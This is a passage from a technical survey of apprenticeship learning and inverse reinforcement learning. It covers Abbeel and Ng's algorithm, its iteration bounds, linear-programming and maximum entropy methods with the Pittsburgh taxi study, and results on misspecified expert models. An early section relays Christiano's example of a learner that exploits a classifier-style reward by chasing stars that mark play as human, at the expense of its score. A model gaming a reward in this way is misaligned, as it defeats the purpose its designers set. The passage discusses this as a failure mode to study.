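The learner can achieve these totals by tossing a coin before each trip to choose between the two policies. The distance to the expert has fallen to $\sqrt5\approx2.2$, and the next weights are $(4,5)-(5,3)=(-1,2)$. They penalise the right lane because the mixture uses it more than the expert does, even though the expert may not dislike that lane. The penalty pushes the next policy to use it less.

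### The reward as a classifier

Step 2 is the same problem as training a *support vector machine*, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. One group contains only the expert's totals, and the other contains the totals of all the policies found so far. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano drew out what this implies. The "reward function" is a test for whether behaviour came from the expert, and reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that passes the test. The two sides are playing a zero-sum game. This is also why the classifier has to train against every earlier policy, because if it trained only against the latest one, the two could go round in circles for ever. (Adversarial imitation methods later used the same game with neural networks.)

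Christiano describes how this can fail in a video game where the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. Collecting a star then identifies the player as human with certainty, so the classifier rewards it. A learner trained on that reward spends its time trying to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. Abbeel and Ng's proof rules this out by assuming that the learner can find the best policy for any reward in the class. Christiano suggested having the human look at what the classifier had learned, then demonstrate again without collecting stars.

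### Five million iterations, or thirty

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after at most

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

iterations. They tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions with one feature for each. If we rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1 and ask for an error of 0.01, the formula gives $64/0.0001\times\ln 6400$, or about 5.6 million iterations, before any hidden constant. The explicit inequality in the proof gives about 8.6 million, because it guarantees an improvement of less than one part in a million per iteration. In the experiment a few dozen iterations were enough, and Abbeel and Ng's plot of the distance to the expert covers only 30. The projection version converged slightly faster than the other.

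In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) later recognised that the projection version is the Frank-Wolfe optimisation method from 1956. Known results about that method remove the logarithm from the bound. Zahavy and colleagues also suggested a variant that takes "away steps", which reduce the weight of bad policies left in the mixture from early rounds. Its number of iterations grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, although the rate depends on a geometric property of the task that they could not bound. The variant converged faster in a 5 by 5 grid and a driving simulator.

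The bound on demonstrations is just as pessimistic. To succeed with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to record

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories, which for the grid at 95 per cent confidence comes to about 10 million. The formula is more useful for what it leaves out. As Ge, in lecture slides also titled *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, emphasises, the requirement depends on the number of features and not on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy.

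The second grid experiment supports this. Moves failed 30 per cent of the time, and about a tenth of the regions carried a reward. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with one that repeated the expert's action in squares the demonstrations covered and acted at random elsewhere, and with two simple policies that behaved the same way throughout a region. Their algorithm approached the expert's performance with only a few trajectories, far fewer than the copying algorithm needed, and the two region-based policies never reached it. The comparison favours apprenticeship learning, though, because it was given the grid's exact dynamics and features that matched the true reward. Its score was also that of the best policy on its list, which a user could not have identified without knowing the reward.

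### Nice and nasty drivers

For the driving test, Abbeel and Ng wrote a simulator of a three-lane motorway. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. Three of its five actions steer it into one of the lanes, and the other two take it off the road to the left or right. Fifteen features describe the situation, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

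One of the authors demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, giving 1,200 samples per style at ten per second. The "nice" driver put avoiding collisions first, then preferred the right lane, the middle lane and the left lane, in that order. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. Two others kept to the right. One left the road to avoid cars, and the other drove off the road and came back on to hit them. The last stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 iterations on each style, then chose one of the policies it produced by inspection. The table shows the share of time the demonstrator and the chosen policy spent in collisions, along with some of the weights that produced the policy.

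| Style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learned | Weight on collisions | Weight on left lane | Weight on middle lane | Weight on right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 |
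| Middle lane | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

The learned cars recognisably drove in the demonstrated styles, and the signs on the collision weights mostly make sense. Other aspects of the driving matched less closely. For instance, the nasty demonstrator spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32 per cent there. There was no true reward to score the policies against, so success was judged by looking at how they drove.

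Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not recover the expert's reward, and the learned weights are consistent with this. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left, but the weights for the two lanes are almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The middle-lane driver had no stated preference between the other two lanes, yet the right lane's penalty is nearly twice the left's. As in the worked example, each set of weights partly reflects the errors of earlier policies.

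A mixture of policies can also match the expert's totals without matching the expert's individual trips. For example, a mixture that keeps left on half its trips and right on the other half has the same lane totals as an expert who splits every trip evenly between the left and right lanes. Many policies and mixtures can fit the same totals, and the maximum entropy method later provided a principle for choosing one.

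The driving test also did not test the argument about transfer, because the learned cars drove in the same simulator used for the demonstrations. Later projects did test transfer. Ge's slides describe 2008 work by Kolter, Abbeel and Ng on a four-legged robot whose reward had 25 features. They learned the weights from one walk across a fairly simple board, with about 20 labelled foot placements, and then used them to plan paths over terrain not used in training.

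### Why the inner loop is expensive

Each driving style took thirty iterations, and each iteration is a complete reinforcement learning run with a new reward, so the five styles took 150 runs. This was practical for Abbeel and Ng because they knew the dynamics and could solve a simplified version of the driving task with discrete states. Syed and Schapire identify two computationally demanding steps in each iteration: finding the best policy for the current weights and computing that policy's feature expectations. They reduced the number of iterations from the order of $k\log k$ to $\log k$, but each iteration still contains both steps.

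Solving the forward problem approximately doesn't help much, at least in theory. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) extends the iteration bound to approximate solvers, replacing the factor $1/\epsilon^2$ with $1/(\epsilon^2-\epsilon_{\mathrm{RL}})$, where $\epsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the solver's error. To get within 0.1 of the expert, the solver's error must be below 0.01 in each inner run. The paper's quantum algorithm would make each iteration quadratically faster in the number of features and actions, but its running time grows much more steeply as the error tolerance shrinks.

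When the dynamics are unknown, the learner has to find rewards by exploring. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the problem with a tree in which the learner turns left or right at every step, and only the final positions can carry a reward. The expert always turns left. A guessed reward can wrongly put a +1 on any other endpoint, and the learner may have to search the whole tree to find it. A 30-step tree has more than a billion endpoints, and the next guess can move the reward somewhere else. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the standard loop needs on the order of $|A|^T$ environment steps in the worst case, for $|A|$ actions and $T$ steps per trajectory. They call the approach counter-intuitive because it turns the relatively easy problem of imitation into a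 series of harder ones. Real tasks are usually easier than the tree, and in some of them a specialised planner can solve the forward problem quickly.

### One linear program instead of a loop

Abbeel and Ng ended their paper by suggesting that one might work directly with how often a policy visits each state. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, did this. Their unknowns $x_{sa}$ are the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, known together as its *occupancy measure*. A set of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the visits to every state balance:

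$$\sum_a x_{sa}=\alpha_s+\gamma\sum_{s',a}x_{s'a}\,p(s\mid s',a)$$

The left side counts the visits to $s$. The right side is the probability $\alpha_s$ of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from all states. Because each feature's total is a weighted sum of the $x_{sa}$, the whole problem becomes one linear program. It maximises a single number $B$, subject to the balance equations and to

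$$B\le\sum_{s,a}\phi_i(s,a)\,x_{sa}-\mu_{E,i}\quad\text{for every feature } i$$

The policy then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x_{sa}/\sum_{a'}x_{sa'}$. The program works without guessing a reward or solving a separate forward problem, and it returns one ordinary policy, so there is no need to pick a policy at random before each trip.

Syed and colleagues assume that more of every feature is good, or at least harmless. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good can include both it and its negative. Apart from errors in estimating the totals, the expert's policy gives $B=0$, so the best $B$ is at least 0. If the best $B$ is positive, the apprentice beats the expert on every feature and therefore under every allowed reward.

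On a 128 by 128 grid with 64 features, the program took 80 seconds on a desktop computer to reach 95 per cent of the expert's value. Syed and Schapire's loop took 308 seconds with its faster standard solver. The gap widens as features are added: on a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features, the program took 11 seconds and the loop took 1,402.

The linear program improved on a poor expert by less than the loop did. In a driving simulator, Syed and colleagues used an expert who drove fast with no regard for collisions or the edge of the road. Averaged over 10,000 randomly drawn true rewards, the expert scored 8.25, the linear program 8.84 and the loop 9.83. When several policies beat the expert, the linear program doesn't provide a good way to choose among them. It also requires known dynamics and a variable for every state-action pair, which would mean 12.8 million variables for the merging car,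 with its 3.2 million states and four actions.

### Adding a prior belief about costs

Every linear program has a partner, called its *dual*, and the dual of a program over visits is a program over values and rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses this dual to test whether a reward is compatible with several imperfect demonstrators. The reward is compatible if some function on the states satisfies Bellman's inequalities and puts every demonstrator within an allowed distance of the best possible score. A linear program can check this without any trial runs.

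Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, work with the same dual but add a rough guess $\hat c$ at the expert's costs. They look for a cost function $c$ that minimises

$$\alpha\lVert c-\hat c\rVert_2^2+\big(\rho_c(\pi_E)-\rho_c^*\big)$$

where $\rho_c(\pi_E)$ is what the expert's behaviour costs under $c$ and $\rho_c^*$ is the lowest cost that any policy could achieve. The bracket measures how far the expert is from optimal, and $\alpha$ sets how much the prior guess counts against the demonstrations. With $\alpha=0$, the problem reduces to earlier apprenticeship learning, in which any cost function that explains the expert is as good as any other. Their algorithm adjusts the costs, values and visits together in small steps based on samples, so it has no inner loop.

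Junca and Leiva tested the algorithm on a shop that holds up to 15 units of stock. The true ordering cost, holding cost and selling price were 3, 0.5 and 15. The expert behaved as if they were 5, 8 and 15, and so kept too little stock. The prior guess was 4, 2 and 14. The algorithm recovered 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1, and its policy was optimal except at the five highest stock levels. The recovered ordering cost and selling price were closer to the truth than the prior guess, but the holding cost was further away, having moved towards the expert's mistaken value. Most of the improvement over the expert's costs therefore came from a sensible prior. The bound on the number of steps also grows with the cube of the number of states, and Junca and Leiva leave large problems and the choice of $\alpha$ to future work.

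## Predicting taxi routes with the maximum entropy method

Many policies and mixtures of policies match the expert's feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a rule for choosing. They wanted to predict which streets a taxi driver would take across Pittsburgh, so they needed a probability for every possible route.

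A second problem is that real drivers are inconsistent. Suppose a driver makes the same trip ten times, taking the motorway six times and a back road four times. A reward function can make both choices optimal only if it scores the two routes equally. Maximum margin planning, a 2006 method by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated route scores clearly higher than every alternative. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the method has difficulty when no such function exists. This happens often, because drivers make mistakes and react to much that a map doesn't show.

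### The least committed distribution

Ziebart and colleagues assign a probability $P(\zeta)$ to each whole path $\zeta$. A path has feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as its miles of motorway and its number of left turns, and its reward is the weighted sum $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$. They choose the probabilities so that the average feature counts under $P$ equal the average $\tilde f$ in the drivers' records.

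Many distributions meet this condition. Suppose three routes lead from A to B. Route 3 uses the motorway, routes 1 and 2 have identical features, and the driver takes the motorway on 60 per cent of trips. Giving the three routes 40, 0 and 60 per cent matches the observed motorway use, and so does 20, 20 and 60. But the first distribution favours route 1 over route 2, which nothing in the features supports. The *principle of maximum entropy*, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957, selects the distribution with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$, among those that fit the data. This is the most spread-out one, which here is 20, 20 and 60.

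To find this distribution in general, attach a multiplier $\theta$ to the feature condition and a multiplier $\lambda$ to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\zeta)-1+\theta\cdot f_\zeta+\lambda=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}$$

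The multipliers $\theta$ are the reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. $Z(\theta)$ is the *partition function*, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all possible paths. Dividing each path's exponentiated reward by $Z(\theta)$ gives its probability.

The formula describes an expert who usually takes good routes, sometimes mediocre ones and very rarely terrible ones. Every possible route has a nonzero probability, so a single odd trip can't rule out a reward function.

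### Fitting the weights

The best weights are those that make the recorded trips most probable. Per trip, the average log-likelihood and its gradient are

$$L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta),\qquad \nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta$$

The gradient of $L$ is the expert's feature counts minus the counts expected under the current weights. If the drivers use more motorway than the current weights predict, gradient ascent raises the weight on motorways. At the maximum the two sets of counts are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds, and the fitted distribution has the same expected reward as the drivers under any weighting of these features. When the dynamics are deterministic, every local maximum of $L$ is a global maximum, so gradient ascent with small steps reaches the best fit from any starting point.

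The projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm used a similar difference as its new weights in each round. Here the program adds a fraction of the difference to its existing weights. It ends with one set of weights and one stochastic policy.

In the three-route example, let the only feature be "uses the motorway", which is 1 for route 3 and 0 for the others. With $\theta=0$, each route has a probability of one third, so the gradient is $0.6-0.33=0.27$ and the weight rises. It stops rising when $e^\theta/(e^\theta+2)=0.6$, which gives $e^\theta=3$ and $\theta\approx1.1$. If the driver had taken the motorway on every trip, the gradient would never reach zero and the weight would grow without limit, so we need the trips on back roads to estimate how strongly the driver prefers the motorway.

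### A third each, or 50, 25 and 25

Some earlier methods also allowed for noisy experts but assigned probabilities one action at a time. In Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007), the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward for taking the action and behaving optimally from then on.

Ziebart and colleagues compare the two approaches on a map with three equally good paths from A to B. At A, the driver can take road 3 all the way to B, or a road that later forks into paths 1 and 2. Both first moves lead to equally good trips, so the action-by-action model gives each a probability of 50 per cent. It then splits the second road's 50 per cent evenly at the fork, so paths 1 and 2 get 25 per cent each. The maximum entropy model gives each of the three paths a probability of one third.

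The 50–25–25 split depends on where the junctions are. If all three roads meet at B, the action-by-action model gives each path a probability of one third on the way back. Researchers call this dependence *label bias*, and it distorts the inferred reward. If a driver uses the three paths equally often, fitting the action-by-action model makes paths 1 and 2 appear better than path 3 by $\log 2$, or about 0.7 units of reward.

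Whole-path probabilities also depend on how the map divides the paths. If a mapmaker splits path 1 into two nearly identical variants, each of the four resulting paths gets a quarter of the trips, so the two variants together get half.

### The backward and forward passes

A trip with 50 junctions and two choices at each has about $10^{15}$ possible paths, too many to add up one by one. But paths that pass through the same state share everything that comes after it, so a program can build the sum one state at a time. Let $Z_s$ be the sum of exponentiated rewards over all paths from state $s$ to the destination, and $Z_{s,a}$ the part of that sum that starts with action $a$. Then

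$$Z_{s,a}=e^{r(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,Z_{s'},\qquad Z_s=\sum_a Z_{s,a}$$

The *backward pass* starts at the destination, where $Z$ is 1, and repeats this calculation outward across the map. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is then $\pi(a\mid s)=Z_{s,a}/Z_s$. The *forward pass* starts with all the probability at the trip's origin and moves it along, one time step after another:

$$D_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}D_t(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

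Adding up $D_t(s)$ over time gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying these numbers by each state's features and summing over states gives the expected feature counts for the gradient.

In the three-path example, suppose every road costs 1 except road 3, which costs 2, so every path costs 2. At the fork, $Z=2e^{-1}\approx0.74$. At A, the road to the fork has weight $e^{-1}\times2e^{-1}\approx0.27$ and road 3 has weight $e^{-2}\approx0.14$. The driver therefore heads for the fork with probability two thirds, which the forward pass divides equally between paths 1 and 2. The backward pass gives the fork road twice the weight of road 3 because two good paths lie beyond it, whereas $Q^*$ depends only on the best one.

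When written in logarithms, the backward pass is Bellman's equation with a softer operation in place of the maximum. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the corresponding procedure *soft value iteration*. The method therefore still has an inner loop, in which the program solves a softened forward problem again each time the weights change. On a road map, it has to do this for each destination.

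The passes involve only arithmetic and need no environment steps, but they require the transition probabilities for every state and action. They also visit every state at every time step. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that their version of the calculation takes time on the order of $|S|^2|A|L$, where $L$ is the length of the longest demonstration. The calculation can be faster on road maps because each road connects to only a few others and a program can skip the rest. A robot arm has continuous joint angles, so its states can't be listed, and later methods estimate the partition function from sampled trajectories instead.

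### Random outcomes and causal entropy

The derivation above assumes that actions have predictable results. For actions with random results, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions. They justified this by assuming that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

Gleave and Toyer explain how this fails, using an example from Ziebart's doctoral thesis in which an agent can take a safe path or a risky shortcut. The safe path has a reward of 1, and the shortcut has a reward of 3 half the time and −100 the other half. The safe path gets a weight of $e^1\approx2.7$, the successful shortcut gets $0.5\,e^3\approx10$, and the failed shortcut gets almost nothing. Because the formula treats the shortcut's outcome as something the agent can choose for a small penalty, it predicts that 79 per cent of trips will be *successful* shortcuts,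 although half of all shortcut attempts fail.

Ziebart's later version, *maximum causal entropy*, avoids this by counting only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows at the time. Its equations are

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

The 2008 pass averages exponentiated values over the possible outcomes, so one excellent outcome can outweigh a disastrous one. These equations average the values themselves, so the shortcut is now worth −48.5 and the predicted chance that anyone takes it is practically zero. The two versions give the same results when the dynamics are deterministic. The resulting choice rule is Rust's formula from the bus-engine study.

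The 2008 passes have another flaw when outcomes are random. Snoswell and colleagues proved that the published passes compute the expected visits only approximately, and the original authors confirmed this. Their proof uses a world in which every action leads to a random state. The passes give every state the same number of visits there, whatever the reward. The 2008 formula for path probabilities gives more visits to rewarded states, so the passes don't produce the gradient of the likelihood they are meant to maximise. (No real agent could visit rewarded states more often in such a world, so in this case the passes are more realistic than the formula.)

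Snoswell and colleagues wrote exact passes and compared them with the old ones on FrozenLake, a slippery grid of 16 squares, using 50 demonstrations. They measured how much value an agent loses by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one, summed over all the squares. The loss was 55 with the exact passes, 634 with the 2008 passes and 597 with the original authors' 2010 revision.

### Twenty-five drivers in Pittsburgh

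Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the records to a road map and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stopped for long enough. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips because they were shorter than ten road segments, went round in circles or had noisy data. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips, around 1,850, and tested it on the other 7,403.

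Ziebart and colleagues modeled the road network as a deterministic MDP with more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each possible move at a junction. The destination is a state where penalties stop accumulating. Each destination makes a slightly different MDP, but they assumed that drivers weigh roads the same way wherever they are going, so they could learn one set of weights from all the trips. The 22 features were the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed range and on roads with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left.

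Even with the passes, summing over every path in a network this large was slow. Ziebart and colleagues therefore summed over a smaller, fixed class of reasonably good paths, which also excluded most routes that go in circles.

For each test trip, a program received the start and the destination and predicted the route. The first column of results gives the average share of the distance that the predicted and real routes had in common, and the second gives the share of trips where they had at least 90 per cent in common. The third gives the average log probability that a model assigned to the real routes, where it could assign one.

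| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-by-action model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest path under its weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

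Maximum entropy came first on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. But it matched only about one percentage point more of the distance than the best version of the action-by-action model, which beat fastest-time routing by more than five points. Most of the gain in matched distance therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences, which both models do. Maximum entropy's advantage is clearer in the probabilities. If the logarithms are natural, the gap of 1.06 in log probability means maximum entropy made a typical real route almost three times as probable.

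The learned weights are also easy to interpret. Ziebart and colleagues converted them into seconds by fixing motorway driving at 65 miles an hour, which gives each kind of turn and type of road a time penalty. Every road segment adds a further 1.4 seconds, which discourages routes made up of many short streets.

Because the method gives probabilities, it can also be used to infer where a driver is going. For each possible destination, Bayes' theorem uses the ratio of the partition function from the car's present position to the one from its starting point. Suppose each minute of driving reduces the reward by one unit and one route to each destination dominates. A driver starts ten minutes from each of two destinations, one to the east and one to the west, and drives until the western one is six minutes away and the eastern one is fourteen. If both were equally likely at the start, the western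 one is now favoured by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000 to 1.

In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues added the time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion to the taxi model. It matched 82.6 per cent of the distance, compared with 72.5 per cent for travel time and about 62.5 per cent for models that predict each turn from the car's location and its goal. They also ran a preliminary test on a survey of how 12,248 Americans spent their day, where the gain was small. Encoding a day's activities took 118.3 bits on average with maximum entropy and 122.6 with a simple model that predicts each activity from the one before.

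Snoswell and colleagues repeated the taxi exercise in Porto, Portugal, with 292,604 road segments and 19,359 trips. Training took about eight hours on a 24-core workstation. Their exact version predicted routes better than a rule that always picks the shortest path, but their implementation of the 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule. This is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh results. The Pittsburgh work used a restricted class of paths, while the Porto comparison used the general passes, which may explain part of the difference.

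### Mistakes that are not noise

The taxi study tested route predictions, but it could not test whether the learned reward matched the drivers' real preferences, because nobody knows those. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a reward that misrepresents the expert is fine for imitation as long as it leads to the right behaviour, but not for finding out what somebody actually wants.

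The second use has attracted people who worry about advanced AI. Stuart Russell is closely associated with the hope that machines could learn human values from human behaviour, without anyone having to write them down. The formula for taxi routes would then have to describe human behaviour in general, including people's mistakes.

The maximum entropy method allows only for random errors, which it assumes are rarer when they lose more reward. But human errors are often systematic. People put off unpleasant tasks, fear losses more than they value equal gains, forget things and hold false beliefs. If a driver never takes a shortcut because he hasn't heard of it, the method can only attribute this to a dislike of something about that road. More data makes this worse, because the method treats the same mistake repeated many times as evidence of a strong preference.

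Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalize this worry. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ together with a *planner* $p$, a rule that converts any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$, and wants to recover $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for *every* reward function there is a planner that produces the observed policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore its input and always return $\pi$.

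Three explanations fit any behaviour whatsoever:

- The person wants nothing and acts out of pure habit.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a *penalty* of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

If the sign of the reward is reversed, and the planner also reverses the sign of any reward it is given, the behaviour stays the same. A driver who takes the quickest road to the airport could want to arrive quickly and plan well, or could want to arrive slowly and always choose the worst route for that goal.

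The earlier kinds of ambiguity were milder. Adding a constant to a reward is harmless, and observing an optimal expert in enough different environments removes much of the remaining ambiguity. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, new environments don't help, because the observer already knows the whole policy and still can't separate the two parts. Whatever policy a machine adopts, there is a reward function consistent with the person's behaviour under which the machine loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

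Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation favours the absurd ones, even though they seem contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to generate the person's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The three absurd explanations consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, which puts them close to that minimum. A reasonable explanation needs extra information about which actions are mistakes and what kind of mistakes they are. The explanation with both signs reversed is about as simple as the reasonable one.

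This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could contrive a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on their judgement that no "reasonable" language would be like that. They conclude that the observer must add *normative assumptions* about the reward or the planner, which no observation can supply. They compare this to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People plainly make such assumptions, since they judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it.

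Maximum entropy IRL gets around the theorem by assuming the noisy planner in advance, so its answer is only as good as that assumption.

### Small errors in the model of the expert

Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the assumed model of the expert can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They studied the three usual models: an optimal expert, an expert who chooses each action noisily, and a maximum causal entropy expert.

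Skalse and Abate first needed a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. They remove shaping terms and other changes that don't affect how a reward ranks policies, rescale what remains to a standard length, and measure the distance between the results. This distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. Subtracting one reward from the other wouldn't work, because a reward and the same reward multiplied by 1,000 are far apart as numbers but rank all policies identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite orders.

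Among the errors they consider is a wrong discount factor, and the algebra of shaping explains why it can be so damaging. Suppose the expert discounts at $\gamma=0.95$ but the observer assumes $\hat\gamma=0.99$. The observer can add $\hat\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for any potential $\Phi$ without changing how well the reward fits. But

$$\hat\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(\hat\gamma-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

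The bracketed term is harmless at the true discount factor, but the last term adds a bonus for entering $s'$. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, each arrival there earns a bonus of 40, which could outweigh everything the expert cares about, and nothing in the record rules this out.

This is a worst case over all rewards that fit the data. A designer who allows only 22 features of roads largely excludes such terms, and Skalse and Abate's definitions let the observer restrict the candidates in advance. But these restrictions can be wrong. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that a mistake about which options a person was choosing between can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference. The taxi study relied on an assumption of this type, that drivers chose from a class of reasonably good paths.

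### Better models, or none

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is well known that the standard models of the expert are wrong in most applications. The paper describes two kinds of response. One is to add detail to the model by hand. Evans and colleagues, for instance, inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue the immediate future. This helps with the biases included in the model, but psychologists have described hundreds.

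Other researchers try to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this requires an assumption from outside the data. They describe one project that either assumed people are close to noisily rational or learned the planner through supervised training. Both are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though weaker than fixing the planner completely.

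In May 2026, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* dropped the model of the expert's noise. Its method needs only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal to define a feasible set of rewards. It then chooses the reward in that set that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a poor baseline policy.

According to the paper, maximum likelihood methods like Ziebart's tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, so if most demonstrators make the same mistake, the mistake gets a high reward too. The paper also proves that the error of a maximum entropy method can stay above a fixed level even on data that would let the new method get as close to the truth as desired.

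One experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the others. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under the learned reward, where 0 is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method. With maximum entropy it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because nearly all the demonstrators did the wrong thing at each portal.

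In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small language model to score solutions to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of up to five demonstrators could use one tool and made errors with the others. The new method scored the correct solution above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average. The maximum entropy method did so 32 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent that a constant score would get.

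The researchers gave the demonstrators complementary skills in both tests, so that at least one of them knew about each portal or tool. Adding more demonstrators would not have revealed a blind spot that they all shared. The method also depends on the stated limits on how badly each demonstrator chooses. When nobody knows these limits, the researchers suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. But such a limit is a claim about the demonstrator's rationality, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behaviour alone can't establish it.

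## Guided cost learning: a robot that places dishes and pours almonds

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, wanted a robot to put a plate gently into one slot of a dish rack. When they wrote a cost function by hand, the robot moved so fast and aggressively that it cracked a plate while it was learning. A person can show the robot the right motion by guiding its arm, so they learned the cost from such demonstrations instead. They used the maximum entropy model from the taxi study, in which a trajectory becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises.

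Two obstacles had kept that model from being used on robot arms. First, it needed hand-designed features, and good ones are hard to think of for robot tasks. One earlier table-tennis system used the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. Second, it had an inner loop, which a program can run for Pittsburgh because it has the map. Nobody has a comparable model of what happens when a plate scrapes against a rack, so a robot would have to search again by trial and error after every revision of the cost.

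### Estimating the partition function from samples

For a cost function $c_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the model gives a trajectory $\tau$ the probability $e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}/Z$. Fitting the cost to $N$ demonstrations means minimising

$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_\theta(\tau_i)+\log Z$$

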